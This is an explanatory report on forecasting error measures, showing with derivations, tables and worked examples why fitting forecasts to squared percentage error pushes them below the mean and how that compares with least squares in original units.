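# Why fitting forecasts to squared percentage error makes them too low, and how this compares with fitting to error in original units

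## Forecasts, errors and what it means to fit a model

A forecast is a number stated now for a quantity that will become known later, such as next week's sales of a product or tomorrow's emergency calls. Many forecasts come from a statistical model, which is a formula with a few adjustable numbers. To fit the model, the forecaster chooses the values that would have worked best on past data. The most common method, least squares, takes the difference between each forecast and the actual value in the units of the data, squares it, and chooses the values that make the sum of these squares smallest. A variant divides each difference by the actual value before squaring it, so that errors are measured as percentages instead of units sold or calls received.

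Fitting a model by least squares, which minimizes squared error in original units, produces forecasts of the average outcome. Minimizing squared percentage error instead produces forecasts below the average whenever the outcome is uncertain, and more past data does not close the gap. The explanation uses a few terms, some of which have more than one meaning in the forecasting literature.

### Actuals, forecasts and losses

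The *actual*, y, is the value that occurs, and the *forecast*, f, is the single number predicted for it. The *error* is f − y, so it is positive for an *overforecast* (a forecast above the actual) and negative for an *underforecast* (a forecast below it). If the forecast is 10 and demand turns out to be 8, the error is +2. Many statisticians use y − f instead, and the textbook chapter *Error measures*, by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, advises people to check that they share a definition before discussing errors. This report uses f − y, as does *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system.

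A *loss* is a rule that turns a forecast and an actual value into one number, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. To *fit* a model is to choose its coefficients, the adjustable numbers, so that the total loss on past data is as small as possible. Suppose a shop models weekly ice cream sales as a + b × temperature. Each choice of a and b gives a forecast for every past week, and comparing those forecasts with actual sales gives a loss for each week. Fitting finds the values of a and b with the smallest total loss. The simplest model has one coefficient and gives the same forecast every week.

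People also use losses to judge a finished model on data that played no part in the fitting, and this loss can differ from the one used to fit the model. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticises papers that rank methods by average absolute error when the researchers fitted only their own method by absolute error and all its rivals by squared error. The rivals do worse partly because they were fitted to a different loss.

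Four losses matter for what follows:

- *squared error*, (f − y)²
- *absolute error*, |f − y|, the size of the error without its sign
- *squared percentage error*, ((f − y)/y)²
- *absolute percentage error*, |f − y|/y

Here they are for four products.

| Actual | Forecast | Error | Squared error | Absolute error | Squared percentage error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
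| 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 101 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90 | −10 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 240 | +40 | 1,600 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | | | 1,702 | 52 | 0.0601 | 0.41 |

The average of the last column, 0.1025 or 10.25%, is the *mean absolute percentage error*, or MAPE, an abbreviation common in business forecasting. The product that sold 200 accounts for 94% of the total squared error but only 67% of the total squared percentage error. The forecasts in the top two rows both miss by 1, on sales of 10 and 100. Their squared and absolute errors are the same, but the squared percentage error is a hundred times larger for the product that sold 10.

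The columns also differ in their units. If the data are in dollars, absolute error is in dollars and squared error is in "squared dollars" (Botchkarev, 2018, *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*). Percentage error has no units. Forecasters often take the square root of the average squared error to get back to dollars, which gives the root mean squared error (RMSE). Taking the square root doesn't change how forecasts rank, so the forecast with the lowest average squared error also has the lowest RMSE.

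Writers use "absolute error" in two senses, and confusing them makes much of the literature hard to follow. Some mean an error in the original units of the data, as opposed to a relative or percentage error. For example, one of the classifications that Botchkarev reviews lists "absolute forecasting errors" in this sense alongside percentage measures. Others mean the size of an error without its sign. This report uses "absolute error" only in the second sense and calls the first "error in original units". Least squares minimises squared error in original units, not absolute error.

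### The target of a loss

Suppose a product's demand next week is equally likely to be 50 or 150, so mean demand is 100. What single number should the forecaster give?

Under squared error, a forecast of 100 misses by 50 whichever way things go and so costs 2,500 every time. A forecast of 80 costs 900 when demand is 50 and 4,900 when demand is 150, which averages 2,900. A forecast of 120 also averages 2,900. The general expression for this product is

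expected squared error = ½(f − 50)² + ½(f − 150)² = (f − 100)² + 2,500.

The 2,500 does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero at f = 100 and positive everywhere else, so 100 is the best forecast, even though demand will never be 100.

Nothing in this depends on the numbers 50 and 150. Write μ for the mean of an uncertain outcome Y, and split the error f − Y into (f − μ) + (μ − Y). Squaring gives three terms: (f − μ)², (μ − Y)² and a cross term 2(f − μ)(μ − Y). The cross term averages out to zero, because Y is on average equal to μ. That leaves

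E[(f − Y)²] = (f − μ)² + variance of Y,

where E stands for the expected, or long-run average, value. The variance measures how much Y scatters around its mean, and no forecast can reduce it. The lowest expected squared error always comes from forecasting the mean.

The *target* of a loss is the feature of the outcome's distribution (its possible values and their chances) that gives the lowest expected loss when used as the forecast. The target of squared error is the mean, and the target of absolute error is the median, the value with as much chance above it as below. The best forecast therefore depends on the loss. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about next week can both reason correctly and still give different numbers because their forecasts are scored with different losses.

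Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of prices for a volatile asset and scored three hypothetical forecasters. The statistician knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean each day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. On absolute percentage error, the pessimist's score was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's, even though the pessimist knew nothing about the asset. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the loss in advance, or telling them which feature of the distribution to report and scoring them with a loss whose optimal forecast is that feature.

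Milder versions of the problem turn up in ordinary comparisons of methods. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series. For one type of series, a rule that repeats last season's values ranked first by MAPE and TimesFM-3 ranked second. When the same forecasts were scored by a scaled absolute error, which divides by the typical error of a simple benchmark instead of the actual value, a classical method called AutoARIMA ranked first on every series length from 48 observations up.

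Fitting a model uses the same arithmetic, with past frequencies in place of probabilities. If demand was 50 in half of the past weeks and 150 in the other half, the one-coefficient model that minimises total squared error forecasts 100. More data brings the fitted forecast closer to the value that minimises the expected loss, whether that is the mean or a lower value. If it is lower, more data makes the forecast more reliably low.

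### Bias

*Bias* is the average forecast minus the average actual. In the example with demand of 50 or 150, always forecasting 100 has a bias of zero and always forecasting 80 has a bias of −20. With only a few forecasts, some of the measured difference will be luck, so bias properly means the difference that persists over many forecasts.

An unbiased forecast can still miss by a lot, and a biased one can be more accurate. Kolassa and his co-authors imagine demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias and an average absolute error of 1. A forecast that is always half a unit below demand has a bias of −0.5 and an average absolute error of 0.5. *Phorecaster365* reports bias separately for each series because an overforecast in one region can cancel an underforecast in another when the two are averaged.

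In this report, "too low" and "biased" are relative to the mean unless another benchmark is named. The median can also be a reasonable benchmark. Suppose demand is 10 on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, so the mean is 20 and the median is 10. A constant forecast of 10 is 10 too low against the mean but exactly right against the median, and it may be more useful to someone who wants to know what a typical day looks like. The advantage of the mean is that it can be added up across days. Over a hundred such days, the shop should expect to sell about 2,000 units, and a planner who adds up a hundred forecasts of 10 will order half of that.

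### Why people want percentages, and how many use them

An average error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. A company that forecasts thousands of products therefore learns little from a list of errors in original units, and if it adds them up, the big sellers dominate the total. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts an example from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series. One researcher declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE, but a re-examination showed that just five of the series had dominated the RMSE rankings.

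Dividing by the actual puts every product on one scale. It also gives managers a figure they can grasp without knowing the business. For example, the Institute for Supply Management's *The Monthly Metric* (2024) cites a benchmark from the research firm Gartner that puts the median error in food and beverages at about 25 percent. Researchers still report MAPE because of its common scale. *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026), for example, includes it because it allows comparisons between call volumes of any size. But MAPE is undefined when any actual is zero. In *Foundation or Formula*, every simulated series with intermittent demand contained a zero, so MAPE was undefined for all of them. This report therefore assumes from here on that actuals are strictly positive, unless a passage says otherwise.

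Gneiting collected four surveys of the measures that businesses and organisations use. Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, questioned people at a conference in Quebec City. Mentzer and Kahn published theirs in 1995. Then came McCarthy, Davis, Golicic and colleagues (2006), in *The Evolution of Sales Forecasting Management*, and Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment*. Gneiting's table gives these shares of respondents:

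| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 9% to 52% is probably overstated. The 1982 figures come from 75 practitioners who wrote down which criteria people *should* use, not which ones their employers used. The 2006 survey rests on 86 replies to 480 questionnaires. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 120 forecasters, nearly all of them at practitioner conferences, and a quarter of these named no error measure. Their working paper also puts absolute error at 31.7%, not 36%. Botchkarev advises reading the surveys only as a trend, and they show clearly enough that absolute percentage error was the most common choice in business from the 1990s on.

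The newer evidence is thinner. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, cites a survey by the consultancy Demand Planning LLC in which 67% of respondents used MAPE or weighted MAPE. That figure combines two different measures, since weighted MAPE divides total absolute error by total demand and is therefore a rescaled absolute error. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their forecast error and offered MAPE as the only way to state it. The average reported error for single products one month ahead was about 40%, though some respondents seem to have entered their accuracy by mistake. Comparable shares from later years are hard to find, and Paul Goodwin, looking back over two decades in the practitioner journal Foresight (2025), thought it impossible to get a complete picture of current forecasting practice.

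Academic practice is different. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that squared error was the most common measure in nearly every field. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of 63 forecasting papers used it and two used absolute percentage error.

All these counts cover how people judge forecasts rather than how they fit models, and they concern absolute percentage error more than squared percentage error. A measure used only to judge forecasts may not change anyone's behaviour much. Patrick Bower, a supply chain director writing in the same issue of Foresight, argues that sales and marketing staff rarely know how their company calculates accuracy, and that the businesses he studied overforecast whatever measure they used. When a model is fitted, however, the computer returns the coefficients with the lowest total loss, so any bias in the loss passes directly into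 the forecasts.

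## Which errors squared percentage error punishes more

Forecasters have argued for forty years about whether percentage errors treat high and low forecasts differently, partly because they compare different pairs of errors. With a miss of 20 units, for example, they can hold the actual at 100 and vary the forecast, hold the forecast at 100 and vary the actual, or swap the forecast and the actual.

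| Comparison | Forecast | Actual | Squared error | Squared percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same actual | 80 | 100 | 400 | 0.04 |
| | 120 | 100 | 400 | 0.04 |
| Same forecast | 100 | 120 | 400 | 0.0278 |
| | 100 | 80 | 400 | 0.0625 |
| Numbers swapped | 100 | 120 | 400 | 0.0278 |
| | 120 | 100 | 400 | 0.04 |

Squared error is 400 in every row, but squared percentage error also depends on the actual value. When the actual is 100, forecasts of 80 and 120 have the same squared percentage error, 0.04, because both miss by 20%. When the forecast is 100, the squared percentage error is 0.0625 if the actual is 80, because the miss is a quarter of the actual, and 0.0278 if the actual is 120, because the miss is a sixth of the actual. The overforecast is therefore penalized 2.25 times as much as the underforecast. *An Exponential Factorization Machine with Percentage Error Minimization to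 Retail Sales Forecasting* (Li, Cheang and colleagues, 2020), which builds a sales model for a footwear retailer in Singapore, compares a pair with the forecast and actual swapped. Forecasting 120 when the actual is 100 gives an error of 0.04, which is 1.44 times the error from forecasting 100 when the actual is 120.

### Forty years of argument

The dispute began with absolute percentage error, where the same three comparisons arise. The statistician Rob Hyndman traces its history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. Scott Armstrong observed in 1985 that MAPE favours estimates below the actual, and he and Fred Collopy repeated the point in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. Spyros Makridakis illustrated it in 1993 with a forecast of 100 for an actual of 150, which is 33% off, and a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100, which is 50% off.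 Goodwin and Lawton (1999) responded in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* that if the actual is held at 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are each 10% off.

Both calculations are correct. Hyndman concludes that debates over symmetry are not very useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem. That seems fair if the aim is to label a measure "symmetric" or "asymmetric". But someone fitting a model wants to know whether the forecasts will come out too high or too low, and only some of these comparisons help to answer that.

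The direction is also easy to state backwards. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler did so in a 2006 paper on accuracy measures, where they wrote that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. They defined an error as y − f, so a positive error was an underforecast and the statement was wrong. It would have been right under this report's f − y convention. The terms "overforecast" and "underforecast" avoid the problem because they mean the same thing under either convention.

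### The forecaster holds the forecast still

A forecaster chooses one number before knowing which of many possible outcomes will occur. In *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, Kolassa describes a point forecast as a one-number summary of the distribution of future outcomes. To match this situation, we compare errors by holding the forecast fixed and varying the actual value.

For the product whose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecaster who starts at the mean, 100, will miss by 50 either way. The squared percentage error is (50/50)², or 1, if demand is 50, and (50/150)², or about 0.111, if demand is 150. Squared percentage error therefore penalizes the miss nine times as heavily when demand is 50.

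If the forecast is lowered from 100 to 99, the squared percentage error falls from 1 to 0.9604 when demand is 50, a decrease of 0.0396. When demand is 150, it rises from 0.1111 to 0.1156, an increase of 0.0045. Since the two cases are equally likely, the lower forecast reduces the average loss. Under squared error in original units, the same change reduces the loss by 99 in the first case and increases it by 101 in the second, so the average loss rises.

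The general rule takes one line. Suppose the forecast is f and the actual misses it by d, where d is smaller than f. An actual of f − d costs d²/(f − d)², and an actual of f + d costs d²/(f + d)². Dividing the first by the second gives

cost of the overforecast ÷ cost of the underforecast = ((f + d)/(f − d))².

This is always above 1. For a forecast of 100 it grows quickly with the size of the miss:

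| Size of the miss | Low actual | High actual | Overforecast costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 105 | 1.22 times as much |
| 10 | 90 | 110 | 1.49 times as much |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 2.25 times as much |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 9 times as much |
| 90 | 10 | 190 | 361 times as much |

For small misses the ratio is roughly 1 + 4d/f, so if outcomes stay within 1% of the forecast, squared percentage error penalizes an overforecast at most about 4% more than an underforecast of the same size. The downward push is therefore weak for a product with steady sales, strong for an erratic one, and absent only if the outcome is certain.

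### What the other comparisons can and cannot tell

Squared percentage error is squared error divided by y², where y is the actual value. For a single actual, y² is constant, so both losses rank any two forecasts in the same order and give the same ratio between their losses. Comparing two forecasts of the same actual therefore cannot reveal the bias. Only squared error has the mean as its target, so the difference must come from how the two losses compare errors on different actuals.

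*A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) defends MAPE against the charge that it favours small forecasts, arguing that it scores over- and underestimates fairly because it grows symmetrically around the observed curve. MAPE does have this symmetry, but the paper overlooks that a forecaster has to choose a number while the curve could still go several ways.

Symmetry can also be judged by comparing predictions that are too low and too high by the same factor. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024), which concerns predicting positive quantities across a map, measures asymmetry this way. For example, it compares a prediction that is 20% too low with one that is too high by a factor of 1/0.8, or 25%. For an actual of 100, these predictions are 80 and 125, and their squared percentage errors are 0.04 and 0.0625. Squared error also penalizes the overforecast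 more, and by the same ratio (625 to 400). The ratio is the same because both predictions have the same actual, so this asymmetry can't explain why squared percentage error leads to low forecasts and squared error doesn't.

Swapping the forecast and the actual value correctly shows which error is punished more, because it is closely related to holding the forecast fixed. The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with demand that can only be low or high and a forecaster who can only forecast "low" or "high". Both possible misses are the same size, but percentage error divides the miss by actual demand, so it is larger when the forecast is "high" and demand is low. If the two outcomes are equally likely, forecasting "low" therefore gives the lower expected squared percentage error.

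Li and his co-authors give numbers that fit this set-up, with demand equally likely to be 100 or 120. Always forecasting 100 gives an average squared percentage error of 0.0139, and always forecasting 120 gives 0.02. A forecast of 110 misses by 10 either way, and the squared percentage error is again (120/100)², or 1.44, times as large for the overforecast. In both versions the misses are equal in size, but the overforecast has a larger percentage error because it is divided by a smaller actual.

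### Small actuals

Li and colleagues say the model underforecasts because data points with small actual values dominate those with large values during fitting. This does not mean that squared percentage error punishes underforecasts of small actuals most.

For a given actual, squared percentage error punishes a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. A miss of 5 on an actual of 10 gives a squared percentage error of 0.25, whether the forecast was 5 or 15. The same miss on an actual of 100 gives 0.0025, whether the forecast was 95 or 105. Misses on small actuals therefore get more weight, in both directions.

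Fitting to squared percentage error pulls forecasts down because the measure penalizes overforecasts of small actuals most heavily. Suppose one product sold 10 and another sold 100, and the model has only one coefficient, so it must give both the same forecast. Any sensible compromise lies between 10 and 100, so it is too high for the small seller and too low for the large one. At 55, the average of the two, the squared percentage error is 20.25 for the small seller and 0.2025 for the large one. At 20, the errors are 1 and 0.64, so lowering the forecast reduces the total from about 20.5 to 1.64.

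An actual value pulls forecasts down when it is small compared with its own forecast. Suppose one product sells 8 or 12 units with equal chances, another sells 800 or 1,200, and each has its own forecast. Forecasting 10 for the first gives a squared percentage error of 0.0625 or 0.0278, and forecasting 1,000 for the second gives the same errors. The minor product's forecast gets no extra push downward, because both products vary by the same proportion. In the ice cream shop, a quiet July week that the model did not predict lowers the forecasts for all similar weeks, but a quiet January week does not if the model predicts it from the temperature.

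A model that can't distinguish cases that are always small from cases that are small by chance suffers from both effects at once. Long stretches of low values in the data make this worse. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average absolute error of about 15 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.6% for bicycle rentals in Seoul. An error of 15 bicycles may hardly matter in a busy period, but the low-demand intervals dominated the MAPE. Squaring increases the imbalance. In percentage terms, a miss of 14 bicycles is 50 times as large when the actual is 20 as when it is 1,000, and after squaring it is 2,500 times as large.

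### The ceiling on underforecasts

Squared percentage error can also be written as (f/y − 1)². If the forecast can't go below zero, the squared percentage error of an underforecast is at most 1, which it reaches when the forecast is zero. Overforecasts have no such limit. Kolassa gives the example of a forecast of 5 for an actual of 1, which is 400% too high and so has a squared percentage error of 16. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (2026), a survey of losses that depend only on forecast divided by actual, describes the unsquared version as penalizing overestimation heavily and giving little weight to underestimation.

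A forecast of zero always has a squared percentage error of exactly 1, and any forecast more than twice the actual value has a larger error. If demand is equally likely to be 10 or 90, forecasting the mean of 50 gives an error of 16 in the first case and 0.1975 in the second, an average of about 8.1. Forecasting zero is useless for ordering stock, but its average error is about one-eighth as large.

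The bias occurs even without these very large overforecasts, though some explanations rely on them. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, no forecast in that range is more than 50% off. Yet a forecast of 100 has an average squared percentage error of 0.0451, compared with 0.0393 for a forecast of 95. The 100% ceiling on underforecast errors strengthens the downward pull when demand sometimes falls close to zero, but at any level of uncertainty, squared percentage error penalizes an overforecast more than an underforecast of the same number of units.

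### The same comparisons without squaring

All of these points carry over to absolute percentage error, but the ratios are smaller.

| Comparison | Squared percentage error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 100, forecast 120 against 80 | equal | equal |
| Forecast 100, actual 80 against 120 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Forecast 120 and actual 100, against the reverse | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
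| A miss of 5 on an actual of 10 against 100 | 100 times | 10 times |
| Highest cost of an underforecast | 1 | 1 (100%) |

For a fixed forecast, the ratio for absolute percentage error is (f + d)/(f − d), the square root of the earlier formula. If the forecast is 100 and demand is either 50 or 150, absolute percentage error penalizes the overforecast three times as much as the underforecast, while squared percentage error penalizes it nine times as much.

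That is enough to produce low forecasts. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, finds that choosing between competing methods by MAPE systematically favors those that predict too low. In McKenzie's theoretical model, from *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting* (2011), forecasters whose loss depends on absolute percentage error shade their predictions downward. The incentive is therefore older and more widespread than the practice of fitting models to squared percentage errors, and *Foresight* was still publishing on it in 2025.

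Squaring does not always give the lower forecast of the two, despite the larger ratios, because it also changes how fast the penalty grows as a miss gets bigger. The penalty for underforecasting is small at first but becomes large once the forecast has moved far enough down. For some patterns of demand, this keeps the forecast from falling as far as it would without the square.

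## The forecast that minimises expected squared percentage error

Lowering the forecast for the 50-or-150 product from 100 to 99 reduces the average squared percentage error, and lowering it to 98 reduces it further. Eventually, lowering the forecast adds more to the squared percentage error when demand is 150 than it removes when demand is 50. Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, worked out where that happens for any distribution of outcomes. Tofallis (2008), in *Least Squares Percentage Regression*, says they took up the problem because some environmental engineers were unhappy that standard prediction methods too often missed by an unacceptable percentage.

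### Deriving the formula

Take an uncertain outcome Y that is always positive, and a forecast f. The squared percentage error is (f/Y − 1)², which multiplies out to f²/Y² − 2f/Y + 1. The forecast is a fixed number, so averaging over the possible outcomes gives

expected loss = f² E[1/Y²] − 2f E[1/Y] + 1.

As a function of f this is a U-shaped parabola, because E[1/Y²] is positive. Its slope is 2f E[1/Y²] − 2E[1/Y], and the slope is zero at one point only:

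f\* = E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²].

E[1/Y] is the average of the reciprocals, not 1/E[Y]. In the running example, the reciprocals are 1/50 = 0.02 and 1/150 = 0.00667, and their average is 0.01333. The squared reciprocals are 0.0004 and 0.0000444, and their average is 0.000222. The forecast is therefore 0.01333 / 0.000222 = 60.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 60 is 10 too high when demand is 50, which gives a squared percentage error of (10/50)² = 0.04, and 90 too low when demand is 150, which gives (90/150)² = 0.36. The average is 0.20. A forecast of 100, the mean, has an average squared percentage error of 0.556, nearly three times as large.

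The expected loss also splits into two parts, much as expected squared error does. Jones, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers*, write it in a form equivalent to

expected loss = E[1/Y²] (f − f\*)² + Var(1/Y) / E[1/Y²].

Expanding the square confirms this. The f² and f terms match the earlier expression, and the constant left over is 1 − E[1/Y]²/E[1/Y²], which equals the last term above because the variance of 1/Y is E[1/Y²] − E[1/Y]². No forecast can reduce the last term, which is 0.20 in the running example. The other term is the error added by moving away from f\*. Here E[1/Y²] is 1/4,500, so the expected squared percentage error is 40²/4,500 = 0.356 higher for a forecast of 100 than for a forecast of 60.

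The curve is a parabola centred on f\*, so forecasts of 40 and 80 have the same expected loss, as do forecasts of 0 and 120. For any product, a forecast of zero has an expected loss of 1, and any forecast more than twice f\* has a higher expected loss.

Y doesn't need to have the same distribution every time. Park and Stefanski derived the formula for an outcome given some known information, and illustrated it by predicting a county's gasoline sales from its population. For the ice cream shop, Y is sales in a week with a particular temperature, and the relevant mean is the mean for weeks with that temperature.

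### The same answer as a reweighted mean

Squared percentage error is squared error multiplied by 1/y², where y is the actual value. Gneiting proves that when a loss is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the best forecast is still the same type of quantity, such as a mean, but of a different distribution. For squared percentage error, it is the mean of the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by 1/y² and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

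The expected weighted loss is a sum of terms p × w × (f − y)², where f is the forecast, p is the probability of outcome y, and w is that outcome's weight. Dividing the sum by the total of all the p × w doesn't change which f minimises it. The result is ordinary expected squared error under new probabilities proportional to p × w, so the mean under those probabilities minimises it.

In the running example, the weights are 1/50² and 1/150², a ratio of nine to one. They change the probabilities of demand being 50 and 150 from 50% each to 90% and 10%, so the weighted mean is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60. Fitting to squared percentage error therefore gives the same forecast as least squares would if demand were 50 nine times out of ten.

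A fair die illustrates the reweighting with more outcomes. *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) treats each roll as a day's demand, so the mean is 3.5.

| Roll | Real chance | Weight (1/y²) | Chance after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 0.111 | 7% |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 0.0625 | 4% |
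| 5 | 1 in 6 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | 0.0278 | 2% |

The reweighted mean is 2.45/1.4914, or about 1.64, less than half the true mean. Its average squared percentage error is 0.33, against 1.19 for a forecast of 3.5. The mean of a die therefore does worse on this measure than forecasting zero every day. (For absolute percentage error the best forecast of the die is 2, as SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011), a blog post from the software company, recounts. So squaring lowers the forecast for the die, but in the running example it raises it, from 50 to 60.)

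Because of this reweighting, the best forecast under squared percentage error can fall when a possible outcome rises. Suppose the high outcome in the running example increases from 150 to 1,500, with the chances unchanged. Mean demand rises from 100 to 775, but the best forecast falls from 60 to 51.6, because the low outcome now has 900 times the weight of the high one, up from nine times.

Differentiating f\* with respect to one outcome shows that raising the outcome raises the forecast only while the outcome is below twice the forecast. Raising it past that point lowers the forecast, because the outcome's loss of weight outweighs its increase in size. If demand is 50 half the time and one other value the rest of the time, the forecast cannot exceed about 60.4, however large the other value is.

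The one-coefficient model, when fitted to past data, forecasts the sum of 1/y divided by the sum of 1/y². This forecast approaches f\* as the amount of data grows, provided E[1/Y] and E[1/Y²] are finite. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves a similar result for the Nash–Sutcliffe loss, a related loss used in hydrology that divides the squared error over a whole series by that series' squared spread around its own mean. The weight again depends only on the actuals, and as the number of series grows, the fitted values converge to a reweighted mean that generally differs from the plain mean.

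Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that the Nash–Sutcliffe target equals the mean when the distribution is symmetric around a single constant level, since a series and its mirror image have the same spread and so get the same weight. Under squared percentage error, the best forecast can be below the mean even when the distribution is symmetric. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the mean is 100 but the best forecast is 60. Skewed data can make this bias larger.

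### Why the forecast is never above the mean

Park and Stefanski noted in 1998 that their predictor is always smaller than the mean. One way to prove this uses the *harmonic mean*, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, 1/E[1/Y]. In the running example, the harmonic mean is 1/0.01333 = 75.

The harmonic mean is the forecast whose percentage errors average zero. The average percentage error of a forecast f is f × E[1/Y] − 1, which is zero when f = 1/E[1/Y]. For example, a forecast of 75 is 50% too high when demand is 50 and 50% too low when demand is 150.

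The proof has two steps.

1. *The best forecast is at most the harmonic mean.* The variance of 1/Y can't be negative, so E[1/Y²] is at least E[1/Y]². Putting the smaller quantity in the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so f\* = E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²] is at most E[1/Y]/E[1/Y]², which is 1/E[1/Y].

2. *The harmonic mean is at most the mean.* Write μ for the mean. The quantity (Y − μ)²/Y is never negative, because Y is positive. Multiplied out, it is Y − 2μ + μ²/Y, and its average is μ²E[1/Y] − μ. Since that is zero or more, μE[1/Y] is at least 1, and so 1/E[1/Y] is at most μ.

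Both inequalities are strict unless Y always takes the same value. They are 60 < 75 < 100 in the running example and 1.64 < 2.45 < 3.5 for the die.

The best forecast, f\*, equals the harmonic mean multiplied by 1 minus the lowest expected loss, because f\* × E[1/Y] equals 1 minus that loss. In the running example, the lowest expected loss is 0.20, so f\* is 75 × 0.80 = 60. It also follows that the average percentage error of the best forecast is minus the lowest expected loss. Here that is −20%, because the forecast of 60 is 20% too high in one case and 60% too low in the other. Minimising squared percentage error therefore doesn't make percentage errors balance, which might have been a reason to accept forecasts that are too low in units.

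The bias also affects comparisons between methods. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (Jose, 2017) compares several rules for combining stock price forecasts. According to its abstract, the rules that always gave estimates below the mean or median generally scored better on measures based on percentage error.

### How far below the mean

The size of the shortfall depends mainly on the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In forecasting, c describes the uncertainty that remains after the model has used the information available to it.

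**Lognormal outcomes.** An outcome is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a standard model for quantities that vary by proportions. Let the logarithm have mean m and variance σ². Jones and colleagues give the averages that the formula needs:

- E[1/Y] = exp(−m + σ²/2)
- E[1/Y²] = exp(−2m + 2σ²)

Dividing gives f\* = exp(m − 1.5σ²). The mean of a lognormal outcome is exp(m + σ²/2), so

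f\* = mean × exp(−2σ²).

If the outcome is lognormal with mean 100 and σ = 0.5, the forecast that minimises expected squared percentage error is about 60.7. This is below the mean, the median (exp(m), or 88.2) and the most likely value (exp(m − σ²), or 68.7). Reweighting gives the same forecast, since multiplying a lognormal density by 1/y² produces another lognormal density with the same σ² and a log-mean lower by 2σ².

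**Gamma outcomes.** The gamma family also covers skewed positive quantities. Its shape parameter k controls the spread, with c = 1/√k, so a large k means little uncertainty. If θ is the scale, the mean is kθ. For k above 2, the two averages are

- E[1/Y] = 1/((k − 1)θ)
- E[1/Y²] = 1/((k − 1)(k − 2)θ²)

so f\* = (k − 2)θ, or

f\* = mean × (k − 2)/k.

Multiplying a gamma density by 1/y² lowers its shape parameter k by 2, so the new mean is (k − 2)θ. According to Tofallis, Park and Stefanski applied their formula to both of these families. Jose gives closed forms for several well-known distributions under a wider set of measures.

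**Small spread, any distribution.** When the outcome stays fairly close to its mean, the particular family hardly matters. Write Y = μ(1 + e), where e is the proportional deviation, with average zero and variance c². For small e,

1/Y ≈ (1 − e + e²)/μ and 1/Y² ≈ (1 − 2e + 3e²)/μ².

Averaging removes the e terms and turns e² into c². The ratio is then μ(1 + c²)/(1 + 3c²), and for small c

f\* ≈ mean × (1 − 2c²).

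In the units of the data, f\* is below the mean by about twice the variance divided by the mean. For a product with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the forecast is about 2 units too low. Doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the shortfall. By the same approximation, the harmonic mean is the mean × (1 − c²), about halfway between f\* and the mean.

The table gives the shortfall for three kinds of outcome. The "two equal chances" column is for demand that, like the running example, is equally likely to be c × mean above or below the mean. In this case the formula simplifies to mean × (1 − c²)/(1 + c²).

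| Coefficient of variation (c) | Two equal chances | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% below the mean | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 7.5% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 15.8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 55% | 98% |
| 1.0 | undefined (low outcome is zero) | 75% | 100% (forecast is zero) |

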